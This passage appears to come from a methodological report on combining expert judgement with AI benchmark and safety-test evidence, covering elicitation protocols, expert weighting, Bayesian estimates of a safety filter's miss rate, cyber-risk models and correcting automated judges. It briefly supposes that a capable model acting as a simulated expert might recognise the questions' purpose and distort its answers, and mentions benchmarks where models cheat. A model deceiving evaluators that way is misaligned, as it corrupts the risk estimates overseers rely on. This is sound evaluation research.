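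The first step is to have reviewers who know neither the original scores nor the panel's estimate re-score a random sample. Suppose they check 100 results, 60 passes and 40 failures, and find that 15 of the failures were good solutions and 3 of the passes were bad ones. The corrected score is 72% rather than 60%, so scoring errors account for 12 points of the 20-point gap, give or take about 8 because the sample is small. The evaluators should also include some items whose correct score they already know, to measure the reviewers' own errors. LeadDev describes a similar precaution in METR's study of maintainers, where the researchers mixed in human-written code. Planting a few problems with known mistakes might have shown Epoch that its early reviewers were missing most mistakes.

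Next, the evaluators inspect the largest differences between the engineers' judgements and the model's results, such as problems that every engineer considered easy but the model always failed. This is the quickest way to find out what is wrong, as it was with the problems that o3 kept failing. But the evaluators must leave these cases out of the error rate estimate, because they chose them for being suspicious.

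They then look for shared causes. If nine of the 15 wrongly failed solutions broke the same unstated rule about names, the benchmark has one fault to correct rather than nine. The engineers' errors may also share a cause, for instance if they all based their estimates on the same impressive demonstration. Removing the suspected cause, by dropping the rule about names or asking engineers who did not see the demonstration, can test whether the gap between the experts and the benchmark closes. Experts and tests can also agree because they share an error, so the random sample has to include undisputed results.

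Evaluators should revise the judgement or the instrument only after they have found the cause of the disagreement. If the benchmark was wrong, its maker corrects it and keeps the old version available, as Epoch did. If the engineers were wrong, they give a new estimate, and the evaluators keep the old one as a record of the error. Some conflicts are about a rule, such as whether cheating counts as success, and re-scoring cannot settle them. The evaluators can publish the result under each rule, as METR did, and state which one they used for the decision. They should apply any change to every model, because correcting only the scores that looked wrong would favour the models that the experts already believed in.

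## Eliciting, scoring and weighting expert judgements

Evaluators can check a judgement only if it is precise enough to be proved wrong. An engineer who says a model will solve "most" of a set of problems can claim to be right whether it solves 55% or 95%. Elicitation protocols are set procedures for having experts give numerical estimates, and state how uncertain those estimates are, before they know the answer.

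### The IDEA protocol

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) used a protocol called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) to estimate how much AI helps criminals at each stage of a cyberattack. In a typical question, the expert is given a benchmark task and imagines a model that can solve that task, but no harder one, more than nine times out of ten. The expert then estimates how likely a criminal group with full access to that model is to develop a certain type of malware.

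Each expert first reads a briefing with base rates, incident reports and similar past cases, then answers alone. The experts then discuss their answers, and superforecasters press them for their reasons. Afterwards each expert answers again, and the organisers combine only these second answers. The discussion is meant to share evidence and clear up misunderstandings, so the experts don't have to agree.

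For each question, an expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two extremes. Organisers usually ask for the extremes first, so that experts don't just add a small margin to their best guess. To compare experts who chose different confidence levels, organisers commonly stretch every range to the same level, such as 90%. If an expert gives a range of 20% to 50%, a best guess of 30%, and 60% confidence, organisers multiply the distance from the best guess to each extreme by 90/60, which widens the range to 15% to 60%.

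The four-part question reduces overconfidence but doesn't remove it. People's 90% ranges typically contain the true value only about half the time. In *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010) tested the question in three studies, each with 21 to 34 health experts or ecologists. The experts' 80% ranges contained the true value 68.1% of the time. In two of the studies, experts were less overconfident with the four-part question than with a three-point one, by 0.61 standard deviations. The 95% interval runs from 0.04 to 1.18, so the benefit could be large or negligible.

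IDEA also takes a lot of time. One risk model can have tens of quantities, and experts must estimate each one for about five levels of AI ability. Murray and colleagues report that a single model can take experts up to a month of part-time work, even though they skip steps that already succeed more than 85% of the time without AI.

### Delphi and the Sheffield framework

In a Delphi study, experts answer a survey anonymously and without meeting, receive a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and revise their own answers, often over several rounds. In the Sheffield framework, the experts meet, and a facilitator helps them agree on a single probability distribution that an impartial observer could reasonably accept after hearing the discussion.

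| Problem | IDEA | Delphi | Sheffield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | Experts give a range and their confidence in it | Depends on how the organisers word the survey | The facilitator asks for the extremes first and challenges narrow ranges |
| Dominance by one person | Experts answer privately after the discussion | Experts stay anonymous | Depends on the facilitator's skill |
| Shared error | Test questions can reveal it, if the organisers include them | Someone must raise the missing evidence | Someone must raise the missing evidence |

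The Sheffield framework suits small groups whose members have different backgrounds and may need help understanding each other's terms, whereas a Delphi survey can include many more people. Neither method protects much against error if all the experts have read the same misleading source, as the three security specialists had.

Discussion can also improve experts' views without improving their recorded ratings. Baret and colleagues describe how the OECD added a three-hour online meeting to its Delphi surveys on AI. Experts repeatedly said at the meeting that they would now rate a question differently, but none changed their ratings when the organisers invited them to. The ratings therefore still reflected misunderstandings that the meeting had cleared up. A second round of estimates, as in IDEA, has to be part of the schedule and short enough for busy people to complete.

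### Cooke's classical model

The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed the classical model, a way to score experts before combining their answers. Experts answer the questions that the organisers care about, as well as seed questions whose answers the organisers know or soon will know. For each question, an expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. These are the values that the expert thinks the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being below.

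The three numbers divide the possible values into four ranges, with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. Over ten seed questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5 true values in them. The calibration score measures how well the actual counts fit these expectations:

calibration = *P*(χ² ≥ 2*N* Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ))

*N* is the number of seed questions, *s*ᵢ is the share of true values that fell in range *i*, and *p*ᵢ is the share expected there if the expert is perfectly calibrated. A range with no true values adds zero to the sum. χ² follows the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is standard for comparing counts in four categories. The score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would match the expected shares at least this badly by chance.

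| | Expected | First expert | Second expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5th percentile | 0.5 | 3 | 1 |
| 5th to 50th | 4.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 50th to 95th | 4.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Above the 95th percentile | 0.5 | 3 | 1 |
| 2*N* Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ) | | 15.0 | 0.89 |
| Calibration score | | 0.002 | 0.83 |

The first expert's ranges were too narrow, since six of the ten true values fell outside them. The second expert's score of 0.83 is the highest possible with ten questions, because a perfect score would require half a true value to fall in a range, which can't happen.

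An expert could be well calibrated and still useless, for example by giving enormous ranges. Cooke therefore adds an information score, which rewards narrow ones:

information = Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/*r*ᵢ)

Here *r*ᵢ is the share of a background scale that range *i* covers. The scale is slightly wider than the span of all the experts' answers. On a scale from 0 to 100, an expert who gives 35, 40 and 45 gets an information score of 1.76, while one who gives 20, 40 and 60 gets 0.56. The organisers average this score over all the questions.

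An expert's weight is their calibration score multiplied by their information score, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. If the two information scores above were typical, the first expert would get 0.7% of the total weight without a cut-off and nothing with a cut-off of 0.05. Being three times as informative barely helps, because calibration scores vary far more than information scores. Organisers can fix the cut-off in advance or choose the one that gives the combined panel the best score on the seed questions. With a cut-off, experts get the most weight in the long run by stating what they really believe.

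Unlike agreement between experts, seed questions can reveal an error that the whole panel shares. Forecasters who underestimate every benchmark result might still give ranges wide enough to include nine of the ten. Their counts would be 0, 0, 9 and 1, for a score of 0.003. But neither weighting nor plain averaging can correct this error.

With only ten questions, an expert's score depends a lot on luck. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the true value only 70% of the time would still miss at most two of the ten about 38% of the time. The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. If one wrong guess about a shared trend spoils all ten answers, as it could with benchmark forecasts, the score will exaggerate how badly calibrated the expert is.

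### Performance weights against equal weights

Weights will look good on the questions used to set them, so a fair test uses some seed questions to set the weights and the rest to score the combined panel. Ten seed questions can be split in 45 ways into eight for setting the weights and two for testing them.

The main test of performance weights against equal weights is Colson and Cooke's 2017 cross-validation. Performance weights scored higher on the product of calibration and information in 26 of the 33 professional studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result this lopsided would occur by chance about once in a thousand times.

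The advantage of performance weighting came entirely from narrower ranges. Performance-weighted panels were about twice as informative as equally weighted ones, but their calibration scores on the test questions were about a quarter lower. Whether that is an improvement depends on the decision: a company planning a budget may prefer the narrower range, but a developer who wants to know how bad an outcome could be has more to lose if the range is too narrow.

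An earlier critic, Robert Clemen, left out one seed question at a time and found no clear advantage for performance weights. Cooke replied that this test is biased against them because it gives experts more weight on the questions they got wrong. The first expert in the example has a calibration score of 0.008 from the other nine questions when the organisers leave out one the expert missed, but 0.0007 when they leave out one where the true value fell inside the expert's range. The expert's weight is therefore about 13 times as large on the missed questions. Cooke's objection to that test is convincing, but he also helped design its replacement, which only shows that performance on some seed questions predicts performance on others.

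Baret and colleagues raise two practical objections: valid weights are hard to obtain, and scoring experts may alienate them. Organisers can reduce the second problem by publishing scores without names, but the first is harder to solve in AI safety. The choice of weights sometimes makes little difference. In an elicitation on ice sheets, performance weights and equal weights gave similar medians for sea level rise by 2050 under strong warming.

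### Finding seed questions in AI safety

A good seed question resembles the question evaluators care about, and the experts don't have access to its answer when they respond. For uplift in biology, the best seed questions are about laboratory trial results that have not been published yet. For hacking, organisers could ask how long professionals took on a task, or how often a new model solved it.

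Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that few people know both a field such as virology and how AI is developing, and few trials exist on which to score those who do. One trial can provide a dozen questions, but they all concern the same participants, so an expert who misjudges what beginners can do may get most of them wrong for that reason alone. In the Active Site trial, weighting experts by their scores would have favoured superforecasters over virologists, even though the virologists may have judged the models' relative effect better.

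Seed questions about AI also go out of date quickly. An expert who knew what models could do a year ago would score well on questions about last year's results but might be wrong about this year's model. Questions with published answers test memory more than judgement, and answers can leak during an elicitation that lasts a month.

A developer could avoid some of this by running its usual tests on a new model and withholding the results from the panel until the experts have answered. Each release would then provide new seed questions with almost no extra work. These questions would be better for weighting forecasts of test scores than estimates of harm, since people who predict scores well may not know how criminals work.

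### The dispute over catastrophe probabilities

Seed questions differ most from target questions when the target is a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not base policy on anyone's probability of human extinction from AI. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the accident records of similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI to be used this way. Astronomers can estimate the risk from a huge asteroid by combining physics with records of thousands of small impacts, but there is no comparable theory of technology and politics. Estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the middle half of AI experts' estimates for extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from 0.25%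 to 12%, while three quarters of superforecasters said 1% or less.

A good record on ordinary questions does not solve this problem, because it hardly reflects errors on rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, showing that the first forecaster is better would take about a hundred million forecasts with a logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome.

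Those figures are so large mainly because only one question in a hundred would have a true probability below 1%. A test using only very unlikely events would need far fewer questions. If a forecaster gave 1% to each of 300 independent events and the forecasts were right, there would be only a 5% chance that none of the events happened. But showing that a forecast of one in 10,000 is too high would take about 30,000 events given that forecast. Nobody has that many involving AI, and using other events, such as floods, raises the original doubt about whether skill carries over.

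Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to expect the estimates to be too high. People who think AI could transform the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also pushes estimates up, because it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who gives zero probability to an event that then happens. Someone unsure whether a risk is one in a hundred or one in a million is therefore safer with an estimate close to one in a hundred. Data on past harm does little to correct the estimates. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that a count of deaths from AI so far would describe current technology, not the future systems people worry about.

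Hickman (2024) defends collecting numerical forecasts in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*. She worked at the forecasting site Metaculus and previously at the Forecasting Research Institute. She argues that people who refuse to give numbers still make predictions, but in words such as "negligible" that readers interpret very differently. She adds that numbers let people say in advance what would change their minds, and that a record on shorter-term questions shows whose understanding of AI has been better so far.

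In her own example, a sceptic puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million, gives a 1% chance to a huge AI-enabled cyberattack, and would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand if that attack happened. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of reaching a risk of one in a thousand already implies an overall risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's estimate. Nobody would have noticed the mistake if the sceptic's views had been expressed in words. But if she can make it in an illustration, despite working with probabilities every day, experts who answer hundreds of unfamiliar questions will probably make similar ones.

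Hickman also cites Metaculus forecasts of a Russian invasion of Ukraine, which rose from 34% in December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, two weeks before the invasion. This supports tracking forecasts over time, but it is one case chosen in hindsight, and invasions have many precedents.

The two sides agree about more than the dispute suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasts of AI milestones, and they mention in the preface to a later repost of their essay that Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel. They also believe the burden of proof lies with people who want to restrict AI development. A reader of the original essay objected that if the risk is unknowable, they can't confidently claim that restrictions would increase it. That objection seems right, and it means that uncertainty alone is not a reason for or against restrictions. Elicited probabilities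 can help people find out where they disagree and which events would change their minds, but they are not reliable enough to settle a decision that depends on whether the risk is 1% or 0.01%.

### Language models as simulated experts

Experts are expensive, and a typical Delphi study takes three to four months. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) replaces the experts with a language model that plays several roles, such as a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer. Each simulated expert gives an estimate with reasons, a model acting as mediator summarises the responses anonymously, and the experts then revise their estimates. Repeating one malware study, originally done with human experts, took five minutes and cost $1.69.

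To test accuracy, Lorenz and Fritz used three hacking benchmarks with published results. They hid one AI system's score, showed the panel the other scores and descriptions of the systems, and asked it to estimate the hidden one. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the estimates correlated with the true scores at 0.91 to 0.98 and were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. Guessing the average of the other scores would have been off by 12 to 20 points.

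The panels were not simply recalling the results. On Cybench, the only benchmark that might have been in the training data, the models were off by 18.9 and 13.4 points when they had to recall scores without seeing the other scores. Their estimates did depend heavily on being able to identify the systems. When Lorenz and Fritz removed all names and descriptions, the correlation on Cybench fell from 0.97 to −0.22.

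Filling a gap in a table of known systems is much easier than judging an unfamiliar risk. On one of the benchmarks, the largest errors came when the hidden system was better than every system the panel could see. Safety evaluators face this situation whenever a new model is the strongest yet, so the average error probably understates the error to expect in practice.

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated three human elicitations with language models. In the malware study, two groups of human experts differed by 16.6 points on average. GPT-5.1 was within 5.0 points of one group, and Opus 4.1 within 12.8. Agreement was worse for counts and distant forecasts, as these medians from the other two studies show.

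| Quantity | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware groups if AI is very capable (10 without AI) | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attacks per group if AI is very capable (200 without AI) | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Sea-level rise from ice sheets by 2050, strong warming | 120 mm | About 65 mm | About 65 mm |

The table shows that the choice of model can change an estimate more than sixfold. None of the estimated quantities has a known true value, so the table can't show who is right.

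Discussion also made a panel worse in the ransomware study. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay and that those who pay lose $550,000 on average. The question was meant to be about the second figure, but four of the five simulated experts in each panel multiplied the two and started from $165,000. The fifth expert in the Opus panel answered the intended question with $575,000, then cut its estimate to $275,000 after learning that the others were much lower. A human facilitator who read the experts' reasons might have noticed the confusion. Lorenz and Fritz found it by reading the models' reasoning, and when they reworded the question, every simulated expert started within 6% of $550,000.

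Simulated experts are overconfident too. The ranges they called plausible contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. They also vary much less than their job titles suggest, so five simulated experts run on one model are closer to one expert than to five. In the ransomware study, different experts run on the same model differed by 2.4 points on average before the discussion and only 0.5 afterwards. The same expert run on different models differed by 4.8 points before the discussion and 4.4 afterwards.

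Murray and colleagues also built simulated experts, and report that estimates based on two similar benchmarks were within 3.6 percentage points of each other. This shows that the method is consistent but does not establish its accuracy.

Jackson and colleagues, some of whom also worked on Murray's simulated experts, discussed the idea with 22 specialists at a workshop on AI risk modelling. Some participants were concerned that the approach is new and lacks evidence, but there was strong interest in testing it because suitable human experts are scarce. Policymakers may trust a simulated expert less than a human one, even if both are equally accurate. Because human groups disagree so much on these topics, matching one of them is only weak evidence that a simulated expert is accurate.

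Nobody can check estimates of catastrophe, whether from people or models, against real outcomes in time to be useful, so Jackson and colleagues suggest checking parts of a risk model instead. For example, evaluators could compare an estimate of how much AI helps novice hackers with the result of a trial that measures it.

They also warn of circularity, because the simulated experts are language models much like the systems being assessed. A model might share the blind spots of the system it is judging, and a very capable one might recognise the purpose of the questions and distort its answers. Evaluators could reduce this risk by using older models from several developers. Lorenz and Fritz also consider disagreement between different models a better sign of uncertainty than the spread of final answers within one panel. But models from different companies can still make the same mistakes,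 as Kohli's nine judges did.

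## Combining expert and measured evidence in one estimate

People who have both an expert's estimate and a test result usually need one figure to act on. Suppose a developer builds a filter to block dangerous requests, and a security specialist expects it to miss 10% of them. In a test with 100 dangerous requests, the filter blocks them all. The 10% estimate now looks too high, but zero isn't credible either, because a filter that misses one request in 200 would still have about a 60% chance of blocking all 100.

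If both pieces of evidence concern the same rate, as they do here, Bayesian updating can pool them. When the test measures an ability but the decision is about harm, someone has to build a risk model that connects the ability to the harm. When an automated judge has scored thousands of answers but experts have rated only a few, the experts' ratings can correct the judge's.

### Bayesian updating

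Bayesian updating treats the specialist's view as if it came from earlier trials. If the specialist's confidence in the 10% is worth 20 trials, it counts as 2 misses and 18 blocks. Statisticians write this as Beta(2, 18), a distribution over possible miss rates with a mean of 2/(2 + 18). The evaluator then adds the test results to these counts:

estimate = (*a* + *wk*)/(*a* + *b* + *wn*)

Here *a* and *b* are the expert's notional misses and blocks, *n* is the number of tests, *k* is the number of misses in those tests, and *w* is the weight of each test. With *w* at 1, the estimate is 2/120, or 1.7%. If the testers wrote the requests themselves and real attackers are likely to be more inventive, the evaluator might count each test as half a trial. Setting *w* to 0.5 raises the estimate to 2/70, or 2.9%.

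A more optimistic expert might have expected a miss rate of 1%, with as much confidence as 100 trials would give. The prior for this expert is Beta(1, 99). The miss rate has a 95% chance of being below the upper limit shown in the table.

| View before the test | Estimate, full weight | Upper limit | Estimate, half weight | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(2, 18), mean 10% | 1.7% | 3.9% | 2.9% | 6.7% |
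| Beta(1, 99), mean 1% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

The same 100 tests can therefore give estimates from 0.5% to 2.9%, depending on which expert the developer asked and how relevant the tests seem. More clean tests would make both experts' estimates very small, but even after 10,000 the first expert's would be about twice the second's. The choice of expert matters most when tests find no failures, which is the result developers hope for. If the filter had missed five of the 100 requests, the estimates at full weight would have been proportionally closer, at 5.8% and 3.0%.

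It is hard to establish how many trials an expert's view is worth, because experts don't think in trials. Evaluators usually work it out from a range the expert gives. Beta(2, 18) fits a specialist who is 95% sure that the miss rate is below 23%. If the same specialist had given a narrower range, worth 200 trials, the estimate would be 20/300, or 6.7%, four times as high. Experts' ranges tend to be too narrow, so evaluators should usually widen them before converting them into trials.

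Giving the tests half weight leaves more uncertainty in the estimate but does not correct bias in them. If real requests get through twice as often as test requests, the estimate will still approach the test miss rate with enough tests.

The formula also assumes independent tests, but 100 rewordings of the same ten requests are not independent. If their outcomes correlated at 0.1, they would count as about nine independent tests under the formula for correlated experts, and the specialist's estimate would fall only to about 6.9%.

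### Conservative Bayesian methods

Beta(2, 18) is more specific than the specialist's judgement. For instance, it gives only about a 1 in 6,000 chance that the miss rate is below 0.1%, although the specialist never mentioned rates that low. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) argues that any particular family of distributions is questionable for a safety-critical system with little or no failure data.

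A supposedly neutral starting distribution does not avoid the problem. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) warns that the usual choices can be dangerously optimistic when tests find few or no failures. One of them, the Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), gives an estimate of 0.5% after 100 clean tests. This matches the optimistic expert's estimate, but without any expert evidence in the filter's favour.

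Engineers developed conservative Bayesian inference for safety-critical software. With this method, the expert states only what they can defend. In the robot study, for example, the statement is 90% confidence that the chance of a catastrophic failure is below 0.001. The evaluator updates every distribution that fits this statement with the test results and reports the least favourable answer.

Suppose a specialist is 90% confident that the filter misses less than 5% of requests, and gives no other information. Before the test, the worst-case distribution puts a 90% chance on a miss rate of 5% and a 10% chance on 100%, for a mean of 14.5%. The clean tests rule out the very high rates, and the worst-case mean drops to just over 5%. It can't fall below 5%, however many tests the filter passes, because the worst-case distribution contains no lower rate. This is true even though a filter with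 a 5% miss rate would block 100 requests in a row only 0.6% of the time.

A second statement from the specialist can lower the worst-case mean considerably. If the specialist is also at least 50% confident that the miss rate is below 1%, the worst-case mean after 100 clean tests is 1.2%. The optimistic expert's Beta(1, 99) fits both statements and gives 0.5%, so more than half of that expert's apparent advantage over the worst case comes from the shape of the curve rather than from the two statements. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) shows that the conservative answer approaches the ordinary one as the expert specifies more of the distribution.

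The form of the specialist's statement can affect the estimate more than the tests do. If the specialist were 90% confident that the filter has no faults, the worst-case mean after 100 clean tests would be only 0.04%. An engineer might defend such a statement about a short program, but it would be very hard to defend for a filter that uses a language model, because nobody can list all the requests it might receive.

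The result is a bound, not a best guess. Different questions about the same filter have different worst-case distributions, so a developer can't combine several conservative answers as if they all came from one person's beliefs. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method to tests that may not be independent. This would suit AI evaluation, where many prompts are variations on a few themes.

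### Risk models that connect test results to harm

Weighting can pool two estimates only if they measure the same kind of quantity, as a filter's miss rates in tests and in real use do. A benchmark score and a year's damage from cybercrime are different kinds of quantity, so they can't be pooled this way. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, describe capability scores as inputs to a risk model rather than its output.

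The methodology of Murray and colleagues, which uses the IDEA protocol to question experts, builds a risk model in six steps:

1. The modellers choose a scenario, defined by a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack.
2. They break it down into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that each step of an attack succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack.
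3. They estimate all of these for a world without AI, mostly from incident records and past cases.
4. They choose a benchmark for each parameter and rank its tasks by difficulty.
5. Experts estimate each parameter for attackers who have an AI system that can solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. A simulation combines the estimates into a distribution of yearly damage.

The simulation fits a distribution to each expert's values, then repeatedly draws one value for every parameter and calculates the year's damage. All the values in one run come from the same expert, so an expert who is pessimistic about every parameter produces pessimistic runs. The results can support a statement such as "there is a 10% chance that damage will exceed $1 billion".

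An invented example shows how small changes multiply. Without AI, 10 criminal groups make 200 attempts each, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000, for a total of $20 million a year. With AI, there are 15 groups, 300 attempts each, a 3% success rate and a cost of $600,000 per success. No figure has risen by more than half, but the total is now $81 million a year.

The errors in these figures multiply too. If each of the four figures with AI could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and the errors are independent, the total could be wrong by a factor of four, giving a range from $20 million (the damage without any AI) to $324 million. If the errors all go the same way, the total could be wrong by a factor of 16, giving a range from $5 million to $1.3 billion.

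Shared errors are likely, because an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Jackson and colleagues say that most current models still assume independence, and that this is rarely justified. Modelling the connections takes a lot of work, since five parameters have 10 pairs and ten have 45. Murray and colleagues also leave out the connection between the chance of success and the number of attackers, although easier attacks would probably attract more people. They warn that their method captures uncertainty about average damage but not the rare, enormous losses that may account for much of the total.

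### What the cyber models found

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) tested the fifth step on one parameter, the chance that a criminal group succeeds in developing and deploying malware against a large company. Professional forecasters had estimated this chance at 25% without AI. In a two-hour online workshop, cybersecurity experts saw five Cybench tasks, which had taken the fastest human teams from seven minutes to five and a half hours to solve. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that was the hardest task its AI could solve.

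The experts estimated a 30–35% chance of success with the AI models of early 2025, and 40–65% with an AI that could solve the whole benchmark. Seven experts answered every question, but the organisers excluded two who had misunderstood what was being asked. Some participants also felt inclined to raise their estimate each time because the tasks came in order of difficulty.

The wide range for stronger AI comes largely from a split between two groups of experts who discussed the tasks separately. Five experts gave estimates for the fourth task, which had taken the fastest team about four hours. The three in group A averaged 52% before the discussion and 58% after it, while the two in group B averaged 34% before and 33% after. Discussion brought the members of each group closer together but moved the groups further apart. None of the five gave a final estimate near the overall average of 48%.

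Group A thought that many criminals lack technical skill and would gain a lot from such an AI. Group B thought that competition tasks are isolated puzzles, whereas real malware development involves many connected problems. A trial measuring how much AI helps people build harmless test malware might settle this disagreement, but more benchmark results of the same kind could not.

In a larger application, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) modelled nine types of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. AI available at the time raised the estimated risk in seven of them, and an AI that could solve every task in the two benchmarks raised it significantly further. These results don't show what share of all attack types AI makes worse, because the researchers included only scenarios where they expected it to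 help the attacker.

Nine human experts made estimates for one of the nine scenarios, and simulated experts supplied estimates for the others. The human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and they disagreed more as the benchmark tasks got harder. The simulated experts estimated a lower total risk than the human experts and were less uncertain. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

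The links in these models have very different support.

| Link | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| The AI's benchmark score | Direct measurement |
| Risk without AI | Incident records and expert review |
| Difficulty of the benchmark tasks | Human solve times, or rankings by a language model that experts partly checked |
| From solved tasks to an attacker's success | Expert judgement |
| From separate parameters to total damage | Assumptions about how they vary together |

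For the second link, Murray and colleagues sent one reviewer 12 probabilities, after falsifying three of them and the reasons given for those three. He objected to all three. This shows that a careful expert can notice large mistakes, but not that the other nine figures were accurate. For the fourth link, Lorenz and Fritz's hidden-score tests don't help, because predicting one benchmark score from others involves no attackers.

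Security firms' records may later allow a better check on one of the models. It predicts many more ransomware attacks per criminal group once AI can solve all of BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities. Murray and colleagues expect the increase to be large enough for the firms to see. If it doesn't appear, something in the model is wrong. The cause of an increase would be harder to establish, because AI and criminals' methods are changing at the same time and incident records rarely show whether the attackers used AI.

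Until such checks exist, the models are more useful for comparing options than for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Two models can give very different estimates of total damage and still show the same defence reducing it most. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop pointed out that a model covers only the scenarios someone thought to include, so its total may be a lower bound. The total is a lower bound only if the estimates for the included scenarios are not too high.

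### Correcting an automated judge with expert ratings

An evaluator who wants to know how often a chatbot gives harmful answers could have experts rate a few hundred or have an automated judge score thousands. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) describes this as a choice between an unbiased estimate with a lot of random error and a biased one with little. Prediction-powered inference uses both:

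corrected rate = judge's rate on all answers − (judge's rate on the sample − experts' rate on the sample)

Suppose the judge flags 4% of 10,000 answers as harmful. Experts rate a random sample of 200 of them and flag 7%, while the judge flags 4% of the same sample. The judge's rate on the sample is 3 percentage points below the experts' rate, so adding 3 points to its overall rate gives a corrected rate of 7%.

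Here the corrected rate is the same as the rate from the experts' ratings alone, because the judge flagged the same share of the sample as of the whole set. If the judge had flagged 5% of the sample, the sample would probably have contained a larger share of harmful answers than the whole set, and the corrected rate would have been 6%.

Even when the estimate doesn't change, its uncertainty does. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula for the variance, which is equivalent to

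variance = *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + [*D* − (*θ* − *p*)²]/*m*

where *p* is the judge's rate on *n* answers, *θ* is the corrected rate, *m* is the number of answers the experts rated and *D* is the share of those on which the judge and the experts disagree. The formula assumes that the sample is separate from the *n* answers, which makes little difference when it is only 2% of their number.

The standard error depends on how many answers both the judge and the experts flagged. In the example, the judge flagged 8 of the 200 answers and the experts flagged 14. If seven of those answers were the same, the judge raised one false alarm and missed seven harmful answers. Those eight disagreements make *D* 8/200, or 0.04, and the standard error is 1.4 percentage points. This table compares other overlaps, all of which give a corrected rate of 7%.

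| Flagged by both | By the judge only | By the experts only | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 6 | 1.2 |
| 7 | 1 | 7 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 4 | 10 | 1.9 |
| 0 | 8 | 14 | 2.3 |
| Experts' ratings alone, without the judge | | | 1.8 |

In the second row, the 95% interval is about 4.2% to 9.8%, and getting the same precision without the judge would take about 327 expert ratings instead of 200. In the third row, half of the judge's flags are right, but the estimate would have been slightly more precise without the judge. Giving the judge's verdicts less weight avoids this. With the best weight, about 0.45, the standard error in that row falls to 1.7.

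Having the judge score more answers would hardly reduce the standard error, because the 10,000 it has already scored contribute only about 2% of the variance. Reducing the standard error from 1.4 to 0.7 would take about 850 expert ratings.

Experts can also choose their sample more efficiently. In *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) divide the answers into groups and sample each at a different rate, which can make the intervals substantially narrower. In this example, separating flagged from unflagged answers would barely help, because the judge's seven misses are scattered among the 192 answers it passed. The gain would probably be larger if the judge gave a score, because experts could then concentrate on borderline answers.

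*LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) tested prediction-powered inference by ranking models on three benchmarks with known answers. When only 5% of the items had correct labels, the 95% intervals contained the true value about 89%, 95% and 90% of the time. The two lower figures could be due to chance, but an evaluator with a small sample should not assume that 95% intervals will contain the true value 95% of the time.

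The answers that experts check must come from the system under evaluation, because a judge's errors can differ between models. They must also be chosen at random, since experts who check only the flagged answers will not find the ones the judge missed.

### When the experts disagree

Prediction-powered inference treats the experts' ratings as the truth. If one expert flags 5% of the sample and another flags 9%, the corrected rate is 5% or 9%, depending on whose ratings the evaluator uses, or 7% if the evaluator averages them. The standard error of about 1.4 points measures only sampling variation and leaves out the disagreement between the experts.

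If the experts differ because of careless slips, several ratings of each answer will help. Slips don't cancel out when harmful answers are rare. If 5% of answers are harmful, an expert who misses 10% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones will flag 6.4% of all answers. A majority vote of three such experts would flag 5.0% if their slips were independent.

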